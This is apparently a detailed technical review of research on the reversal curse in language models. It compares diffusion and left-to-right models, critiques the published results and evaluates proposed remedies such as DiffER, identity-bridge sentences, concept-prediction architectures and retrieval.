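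Poems suit this test because their lines almost always appear in the same order, whereas ordinary facts appear in both orders. But the small gap between LLaDA's forward and backward scores comes more from a weak forward score than from a strong backward one. LLaDA leads Qwen2.5 by 4.4 points at producing the previous line, or about 22 pairs, which could be due to chance. Its 8-point lead over GPT-4o is more convincing. Nie and colleagues say that LLaDA beat both models by a large margin, but this seems overstated for Qwen2.5.

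The models' training also differed. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as LLaDA, and OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4o was trained on. Nobody outside the developers knows how many of these poems were in each model's training data, or how often the data included text that gives the lines in reverse, such as a quiz question asking for the previous line. Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with left-to-right models trained on the same data, but only on standard benchmarks. Still, LLaDA's recall is more balanced between directions, even allowing for how few of the poems it has memorized. Its backward score was 87% of its forward score, compared with 50% for Qwen2.5 and 41% for GPT-4o.

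*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that LLaDA fills in its blanks mostly from left to right, with local reversals of one or two tokens, because the easiest token to predict is usually the one after the text it has already written. Dream's order is more flexible. LLaDA's advantage on previous lines therefore probably comes from the predictions it was trained to make, not from the order in which it generates an answer.

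The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) repeats the stronger claim that LLaDA breaks the reversal curse, citing the poem-completion results.

### The same fine-tuning for both kinds of model

In a closer comparison in 2026, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, Dream and three left-to-right models on the same facts in one order only, then tested them in both directions. Two of the datasets cover real parents and children, and each fact in T-REx consists of an entity, a relation and a description. The table shows backward accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

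| Training order | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The left-to-right models had learned the facts, since both Qwen models scored at least 89% in the forward direction on all three datasets. LLaDA's forward scores were 76.7%, 87.7% and 92.3%, and Dream's were 62.0%, 83.0% and 83.0%. The diffusion models were much better at reversal than the left-to-right models, but they still scored between 11 and 48 points lower in reverse than forward.

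Some of the backward answers may come from pretraining, since the parents and children are real people. Llama's 15.9% is for naming a celebrity's parent, which models can often do without fine-tuning. But for prior knowledge to explain their lead, LLaDA and Dream would need far more of it than the Llama and Qwen models, and LLaDA trained on much less text than those models.

Jeon and colleagues again attribute Dream's lower consistency to its origin as a left-to-right model. The learning rate might also matter on T-REx, where it was ten times higher for LLaDA than for Dream. They also conclude that "reasoning-oriented" models such as Qwen3.5 don't automatically escape the curse. But the test can't show whether thinking would help, because they limited each answer to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room to think.

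The backward questions about families also replace "child" with "parent" or vice versa, so the loss of accuracy could come from the new word as well as the new order.

### Reversal or rewording?

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, argue that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA's base model on 1,513 pairs of children (A) and parents (B). The model first made three passes over statements such as "A's parent is B", with random tokens hidden, and then 50 passes over questions and answers about the same facts. They did this for four forms of the question, and tested each resulting model on all four. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent.

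| Question and answer in training | Who is A's parent? (answer: B) | Whose child is A? (answer: B) | Whose parent is B? (answer: A) | Who is B's child? (answer: A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's parent is whom? B | 92.00 | 24.45 | 24.92 | 46.73 |
| A is whose child? B | 6.15 | 83.28 | 13.28 | 0.26 |
| B is whose parent? A | 10.44 | 14.14 | 82.68 | 19.76 |
| B's child is whom? A | 47.85 | 0.99 | 12.03 | 94.84 |

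He and colleagues emphasize the first row, where accuracy falls from 92.00% on "Who is A's parent?" to 46.73% on "Who is B's child?". But rewording the trained question lowered accuracy more than reversing it did. Accuracy was only 24.45% on "Whose child is A?", which gives the same entity as the trained question and requires the same answer.

The other rows show the same pattern. Two of the questions have the form "A's parent" or "B's child", and the other two use "whose", so we can average over the four models to separate the effect of form from the effect of direction.

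| | Same form as in training | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as in training | 88.2% | 15.6% |
| Opposite direction | 30.5% | 9.2% |

Changing only the direction lowered the score by 58 points, and changing only the form lowered it by 73. Once the form had changed, reversing the direction as well lowered the score by only 6 more points. Direction matters here, but the model was so sensitive to the question's form that the headline figures are a poor guide to how much.

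Models trained on such data aren't always this fragile. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the same number of celebrity-parent pairs, and it answered over 90% of forward questions correctly even when the questions used a different word for the relation.

The scoring may also be too strict on backward questions, because an answer had to match the reference exactly and a parent can have several children. In one example from He and colleagues, the question is who Johnny Depp's child is and the expected answer is Lily-Rose Depp, although he also has a son. But the families are real, so LLaDA may have known some of the answers before the experiment.

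### Companies and chief executives

The stronger evidence for He and colleagues' claim is in their second dataset, which contains 1,697 pairs of companies (A) and chief executives (B).

| Question and answer in training | Who is A's CEO? (answer: B) | Whose company is A? (answer: B) | What is B CEO of? (answer: A) | What is B's company? (answer: A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's CEO is whom? B | 83.74 | 77.78 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
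| A is whose company? B | 80.26 | 81.79 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| B is CEO of what? A | 0.24 | 0.12 | 88.04 | 83.97 |
| B's company is what? A | 0.18 | 0.24 | 63.23 | 89.33 |

Here average accuracy fell only from 85.7% on the trained questions to 76.3% on reworded versions. It was 0.2% on questions in the opposite direction, a reversal failure as complete as the one Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

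Wording probably mattered so much less because companies and people are different types of entity. If a question names a company, the answer is always a person, so the model doesn't need the rest of the question. When both entities are people, the model needs the wording to determine whether to name a parent or a child.

He and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to an imbalance in the data for this domain. That explanation doesn't fit the table well. If texts usually name the company first, for example, one direction should be easier than the other, but each model succeeded in the direction its questions ran and failed in the other.

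### A stage with a fixed direction

The question-and-answer stage offers a better explanation. LLaDA's standard method for this kind of training leaves the question fully visible and hides tokens only in the answer. With a masking rate r, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden in the answer}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{question, visible answer tokens})\right].$$

For the question "A's CEO is whom?" with the answer B, the model only has to predict B, never A, even though attention is still bidirectional and the masking rate still varies. Coda-Forno and colleagues' bidirectional models also scored 0% on backward queries when training never hid A, and so did Lv and colleagues' GLM models after next-token fine-tuning. LLaDA's 0.2% looks like the same result. Pretraining in every order doesn't help with a new fact if the model then learns that fact in only one direction.

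Any token could be hidden in the first stage, so the model could practice predicting A. But that stage used each statement only three times, and the second stage then trained the other direction 50 times. By comparison, the model in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* was trained on each fact about 300 times, in 30 paraphrases. Nie and colleagues hid tokens in both parts of the sentence for that test, although they hid only the response when they trained a model for dialogue. Jeon and colleagues describe their fine-tuning less precisely, but they show a sentence with its first name hidden, which cannot happen when the model predicts only the answer.

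If the first stage always put the company first, as He and colleagues describe it, the two models in the lower half of the table would have studied statements of the form "A's CEO is B" and then answered questions from B to A. Afterward they could hardly ever name a chief executive when given the company, which would mean that the second stage alone decided the direction of recall.

Training only on responses doesn't necessarily erase backward recall that a model already has. LLaDA Instruct was trained this way on 4.5 million pairs before the poetry test, and it still produced previous lines almost as often as next ones. It had learned those poems in pretraining, where every token could be a target.

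Dream's results also suggest that the procedure matters. He and colleagues' version of Dream scored 78.06% on forward questions and between 21% and 22% on two kinds of backward question. Jeon and colleagues got 50% and 54% from Dream on similar data. They also used more passes, accepted either parent as an answer and started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so hiding the question may not explain the whole difference.

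A simple, direct test would be to measure backward accuracy after the first stage alone, or to repeat the second stage while sometimes hiding the question and showing the answer. He and colleagues report neither, and they don't include a left-to-right model trained in the same two stages.

### Three proposed remedies

He and colleagues trace the failure to three causes. The first is "entity fragmentation", in which the model restores a name in pieces that don't fit together, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". The second is asymmetry in the data, which contains each fact in only one direction. The third is a shortage of examples that connect a relation to its inverse, such as "parent" to "child".

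Their method, DiffER, has a remedy for each:

- Whole-entity masking changes the first stage. If the random mask hides any token of a name, it hides the entire name, so the model can't guess "New" from "York".
- For 200 of the pairs, the second stage adds the reversed statement and matching questions.
- For 200 pairs, it also adds chains such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ____", where the model has to supply "child".

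The table shows their effect on the model trained with "A's parent is whom?".

| Training | Who is A's parent? | Who is B's child? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.00% | 46.73% |
| Whole-entity masking only | 96.23% | 48.84% |
| Reversed data only | 95.44% | 47.79% |
| Relation prediction only | 95.77% | 49.17% |
| All three | 97.75% | 49.83% |

DiffER raised backward accuracy by only 3.1 points, although He and colleagues say it substantially alleviates the curse. Forward accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so the gap between forward and backward accuracy widened. On companies and chief executives, average backward accuracy went from 0.2% to 2.9%, while accuracy on the trained questions went from 85.7% to 93.3%. On Dream, backward accuracy gains were about 2.5 points.

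Fragmentation affects long names in both directions, so it can't explain why one direction is harder. It accounted for 27% of the errors that He and colleagues analyzed. If that share holds for "Who is B's child?", correcting every such error would raise accuracy from 47% to about 61%.

Whole-entity masking yields only a small gain, even though it makes the useful training examples much more common. Suppose both names have four tokens. With ordinary uniform-rate masking, the child's name is fully hidden and the parent's fully visible in one example out of 630, or about seven times in the whole first stage. Whole-entity masking raises this to one in 11, or about 400 times. But that is still less than one example for every three facts, and the 50 passes in a fixed direction come afterward. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in longer training on whole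 sentences.

The reversed data also had a limited chance to help, since its 200 pairs make up only 12% of the company dataset. Just memorizing those pairs backward could have raised accuracy by almost 12 points if the test included them, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points, even with all three remedies. There is no sign that learning some facts in both directions taught LLaDA to reverse the others, which matches Allen-Zhu and Li's results with left-to-right models.

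All of these experiments used diffusion models with at most 8 billion parameters, and He and colleagues note that models of other sizes may behave differently. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters.

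## Can a left-to-right model learn to reverse without reversed data?

The remedies in the previous sections all train the model to predict A from B, by hiding A, reordering the sentence or adding reversed copies. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Xutao Ma, Yixiao Huang and colleagues report that a left-to-right model can learn "Bob's wife is Alice" from "Alice's husband is Bob" without being trained to predict A from B, if the training data also contains sentences that map each person to themselves. Their simplest example is "The name of Alice is Alice", which contains no information about who is married to whom.

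### Filling a gap in the table

Ma and colleagues first analyze a transformer with one attention layer, which reads an entity s and a relation r and predicts another entity. It pays equal attention to both tokens, so its scores for the possible answers are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r, \qquad W = W_O W_V^\top,$$

where z stands for a token's embedding. Each entity has its own column in W as an input and its own row as an answer, so W is a table of scores like the one that Zhu and colleagues analyzed. But Zhu and colleagues let each score change separately. Here the table is a product of two trained matrices, which links the scores.

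This link affects which table training produces. Many tables fit the training sentences equally well. Building on earlier work, Ma and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, gradient descent moves toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give each correct answer a score at least 1 higher than every wrong answer. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the table is made up of a few repeated patterns.

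They prove that a model trained only on forward facts gives the correct name in a backward query the same score as every other candidate name. This is the weight asymmetry that Zhu and colleagues found, derived in another way. When the training data also includes the identity sentences, the correct name gets the highest score.

A single couple shows why. Let the rows be the answers "Alice" and "Bob", let the columns be the same two names as inputs, and let g be the support that the input "Bob" gives to the answer "Alice". Leaving out the relations, the tables for forward facts alone and for forward facts with identity sentences are roughly

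$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm of the left table is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. The nuclear norm of the right table is 2.24 when g is 0 but 2 when g is 1, because its rows are then identical. Training therefore fills in the missing entry, although no training sentence requires it. If the scores could change separately, "The name of Bob is Bob" would lower the score of every wife's name in Bob's column equally, and the model would still have to guess.

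The proof also needs an assumption about the relations. The identity sentences teach the model to answer "Bob" when it reads "Bob", so something has to make it name his wife instead. Ma and colleagues assume that the embedding of the inverse relation is the exact negative of the forward one:

$$z_{\text{wife}} = -z_{\text{husband}}.$$

They justify this assumption with the pattern described earlier for "king" and "queen", in which a relation corresponds to a direction among word embeddings. In one set of weights from the proof, the input "Bob" gives the answer "Bob" a score 1 higher than "Alice", and "husband" gives every husband's name a score 2 higher than every wife's name. Under the assumption, "wife" is the negative of "husband", so it gives the wives' names a score 2 higher. With "Bob" and "wife" as input, "Alice" therefore scores 1 higher than "Bob".

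The model therefore doesn't have to learn the meaning of "wife". If the embedding of "wife" were unrelated to that of "husband", it would add nothing to the scores, and the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The theorem shows that a left-to-right model can recall a fact in reverse, provided it already represents the two relations as opposites.

### A hundred couples

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched pairs of first names. The pairs were husbands and wives in one task and parents and children in another. They reworded the identity sentence about Alice for these experiments.

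| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, repeated six times | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Training | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Training | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

Backward accuracy stayed around zero with forward facts alone. Adding the sentences raised it to about 50% on both tasks, although no training question contained Bob's name and had Alice as its answer.

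The result depends heavily on the names used and on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Some dependence on weight decay fits the theory, because weight decay also favors a small nuclear norm when a table is a product of two matrices. The 50% result reflects favorable conditions, because Ma and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay and kept all the sentences about a couple in the same training batch.

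The wording of the identity sentence mattered most. When it was "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse and often repeated the name in the question instead. Asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. Models trained with the reworded sentence also made this mistake, especially early in training, and Ma and colleagues consider it the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

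### What the added sentences supply

The reworded sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", states an identity, but it also uses the inverse relation in nearly the same form as the test question and trains the model to predict "Alice".

The experiment is therefore consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion that reversal requires training in which A is a prediction target. But being a target isn't enough by itself. In its experiments with invented celebrities, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to output random names from the dataset without any description, and the model still failed on backward questions after ordinary fine-tuning.

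The recipe is harder to reconcile with the stricter condition that the masking experiments suggested, which is that the model must recall A when its input contains B but no copy of A. In Ma and colleagues' sentence, "Alice" is available to copy and "Bob" is missing. Pan and colleagues' training failed completely when the model could copy the name.

According to Ma and colleagues, the rewording works because it turns reversal into another kind of inference. A model that learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike also lives in Japan, may infer that Mike speaks Japanese. In the reworded data, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so the model may infer that Bob's wife is also Alice.

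These results could be reconciled if training on the forward sentences leads the model to represent "Alice's husband" much as it represents "Bob". Predicting "Alice" from that phrase would then give it practice at predicting A from a stand-in for B. Repeating the forward fact greatly improved accuracy, which fits this idea. But Ma and colleagues report no measurements of Llama's internal representations, so the idea remains a guess.

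The failure of the plain wording is also a problem for the theory. In the one-layer model, plain identity sentences are enough for learning to reverse, because "wife" is already the opposite of "husband". Llama had learned both words in pretraining, but the plain sentences still didn't work. Either the two relations aren't opposites in Llama in the way the proof requires, or the one-layer model leaves out something else that matters.

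As a remedy, the recipe has little advantage over reversed text. Whoever writes the extra sentence for each fact must know both the entity and the inverse relation, and could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". The recipe is useful because it shows that next-token training can sometimes produce a backward answer without any example that leads from B's name to A.

### One concept in two roles

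*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also uses identity sentences, but for two-hop reasoning, in which a model learns "A → B" and "B → C" separately and has to infer "A → C". *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, these sentences cause training to align the internal representations of A and B, so what the model has learned about B carries over to A. Without them, the two representations remain nearly perpendicular and the inference fails.

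Two-hop reasoning may be difficult because B is both the answer to the first question and the starting point of the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that a representation suited to producing a name as output may not be suited to looking up facts about it.

Wang and Sun propose a similar cause for the reversal curse. They see it as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into unified concepts. They argue that a transformer forms its representation of Tom Smith as the subject of a sentence in the lower layers, and its representation of him as a predicted answer in the upper layers. If nothing connects the two, then "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" effectively involve four different people. Grosse and colleagues suggested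 a similar division between layers.

To test this, Wang and Sun replaced names with single units, one for each entity and relation, each with its own embedding. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style models to predict the last entity of each fact. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations. Facts about one group of entities appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn the rule. Each fact about a separate group appeared in only one randomly chosen direction, and they tested the models on the other.

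The models succeeded. Wang and Sun measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third, and so on. The results were between 0.81 and 0.98 for models with one to 18 layers and training groups of 2,500 to 100,000 entities. These are the best scores on the test facts during three million training steps, so they somewhat overstate performance, but they are far above chance.

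This is the most direct evidence that left-to-right prediction doesn't rule out reversal. The models used causal attention and the usual cross-entropy loss, and their training data never contained the test facts in reverse. However, each test entity appeared in facts with several relations, so it was usually the answer to some of them. The models had therefore been trained to produce A, though not from B through the relation in the test question.

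When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Changing the model's depth or using the same embeddings for input and output made no difference.

### Predicting concepts instead of tokens

Wang and Sun's remedy is a model that predicts concepts. They base it on computer scientist Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts an internal representation of missing data instead of the data itself. In their version, a "recognition module" of lower layers turns each name into a vector. A "semantic module" above it takes the vectors for the subject and relation and predicts the vector for the object.

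The standard contrastive loss for this kind of prediction has the form

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(h, c_B)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(s(h, c)\big)},$$

where h is the predicted vector, c_B is the vector that the recognition module produces for B, and s measures how similar two vectors are. The sum runs over the concepts in the same training batch, so the model has to pick out B from among them.

This design keeps causal attention and still predicts the object from what comes before it, but it replaces the next-token loss, and that change probably matters for reversal. A next-token training step on "A is B" doesn't use B's representation as an input, whereas the contrastive loss compares the prediction directly with that representation. If training adjusts both sides of the comparison, as is usual in contrastive learning, B's vector moves toward the prediction made from A. Berglund and colleagues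 thought this kind of change to B would make sense, but ordinary training doesn't make it.

The design allowed models to reverse facts, but its success depended on the number of layers. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over three runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
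| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to "entanglement", by which they mean that learning about one concept disturbs another. Suppose two names activate the neurons of a layer with strengths α and β, and the layer turns these activations into concept vectors a and b. A training step with learning rate η then changes a by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

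The first term is the intended update for a. The second is the update intended for b, and its size depends on how much the two activation patterns overlap. If both patterns have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, a also receives half of b's update. Similar names could therefore interfere with each other even if they belong to unrelated people.

Three results support this explanation. In the experiment without names, extra layers did little harm, so depth alone isn't the problem. Scores fell sharply as the number of entities sharing each first or last name grew, and deeper models scored near zero when that number reached 20. Scores rose substantially when Wang and Sun replaced the end of the recognition module with a memory layer, which in effect gives every name its own vector. A recognition module of two extra-wide transformer layers, with about as many parameters as the memory layer, did much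 worse. The memory layer didn't help models trained with the next-token loss, so separating the names wasn't enough.

The design is still far from a language model. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they have to specify where each concept is in the text, and that the memory layer works because every name refers to exactly one entity. Their test also has the model rank the possible concepts, so it never has to write out the name it has found.

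### Strong weight decay

A third study kept both names and the ordinary left-to-right objective. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 206-million-parameter models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. A typical sentence was "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". The training data included all eight relations for half of the families but left out every "father" and "mother" fact for the rest. The models had to infer these missing facts, for example from facts about sons and daughters.

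All 27 models memorized the training data, but their accuracy on the missing facts depended on weight decay. Below a weight decay of 1.0, they all did poorly. At higher values, some failed while others were almost perfectly accurate, and the outcome varied with the random seed. These higher values are unusually strong for language models, which commonly use a weight decay of 0.1.

Kim and colleagues compared a successful model with a failed one. In the successful model's middle layers, they could identify related people with a score of the form

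$$s^\top M_r\, o,$$

where s and o are the representations of the subject and object and M_r is a matrix for the relation. This form suits reversal because swapping s and o gives the same score if the matrix is transposed. A single matrix can therefore serve both a relation and its inverse. The score was over 95% accurate in the successful model, but often close to guessing in the failed one.

This task is easier than recalling an isolated fact. Relatives share a middle and last name, so the model can copy those and only has to find the first name. Each family has only three possible answers for a given relation, so even a model that ignored the person in the question could score about 33%. The failed model's accuracy was below 40%. But guessing can't explain the successful model's accuracy of over 98%. No training sentence about those families had given the child and asked for the parent.

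The training data included reversed facts about other families, as it did in Wang and Sun's experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also trained on backward questions about other people, but still failed. Reversed examples can therefore teach a general rule under some conditions, but not reliably.

### Returning the sentence to the prompt

Models can reverse a statement in the prompt, so a system could look up the relevant training sentence and add it to the prompt. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. The facts had the same make-up as Coda-Forno and colleagues' Simple Reversal dataset, with 200 reversals missing from the training data.

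The ordinary model again scored close to zero on the missing reversals. In the other version, an "oracle" put at least one relevant training sentence in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. This model was highly accurate on the missing reversals, even though its loss didn't cover the retrieved text. Retrieving only irrelevant sentences didn't help, and neither did training the ordinary model on much larger batches.

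Retrieval worked well only if the model had learned how to use it from training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together. These made up one in eight training examples. Without them, the model with retrieval scored about 12% on the missing reversals.

This method doesn't fix the reversal curse in the weights, because the model reads the answer from its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately sidestepped the problem of finding the right sentence, which they did by using an oracle. Finding it may be easy when a backward query names B, since a text search for B finds "A is B" whichever entity comes first. It would be harder if the question described B in different words.

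The ordinary model's failure also complicates Wang and Sun's account. The entities in its training data didn't have overlapping names, and almost all of the facts appeared in both directions, yet the model couldn't reverse the rest. Giving each concept its own embedding may therefore be necessary for reversal in such models, but it isn't always sufficient. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of entities and the random words that Lampinen and colleagues added to each sentence.

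Thinking offers another way to bring facts into the prompt, because a model can write down what it recalls and then use it. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. On backward questions with no other way to find the answer, the model proposed candidates for A and checked whether each one fitted, which requires only forward recall. It didn't learn to recall A directly from B. The ability it gained carried over to a second dataset not used in the reinforcement learning, whereas adding inferred facts to the first dataset's training data gave no benefit on the second. But the model often made mistakes when checking its candidates, which limited the improvement.
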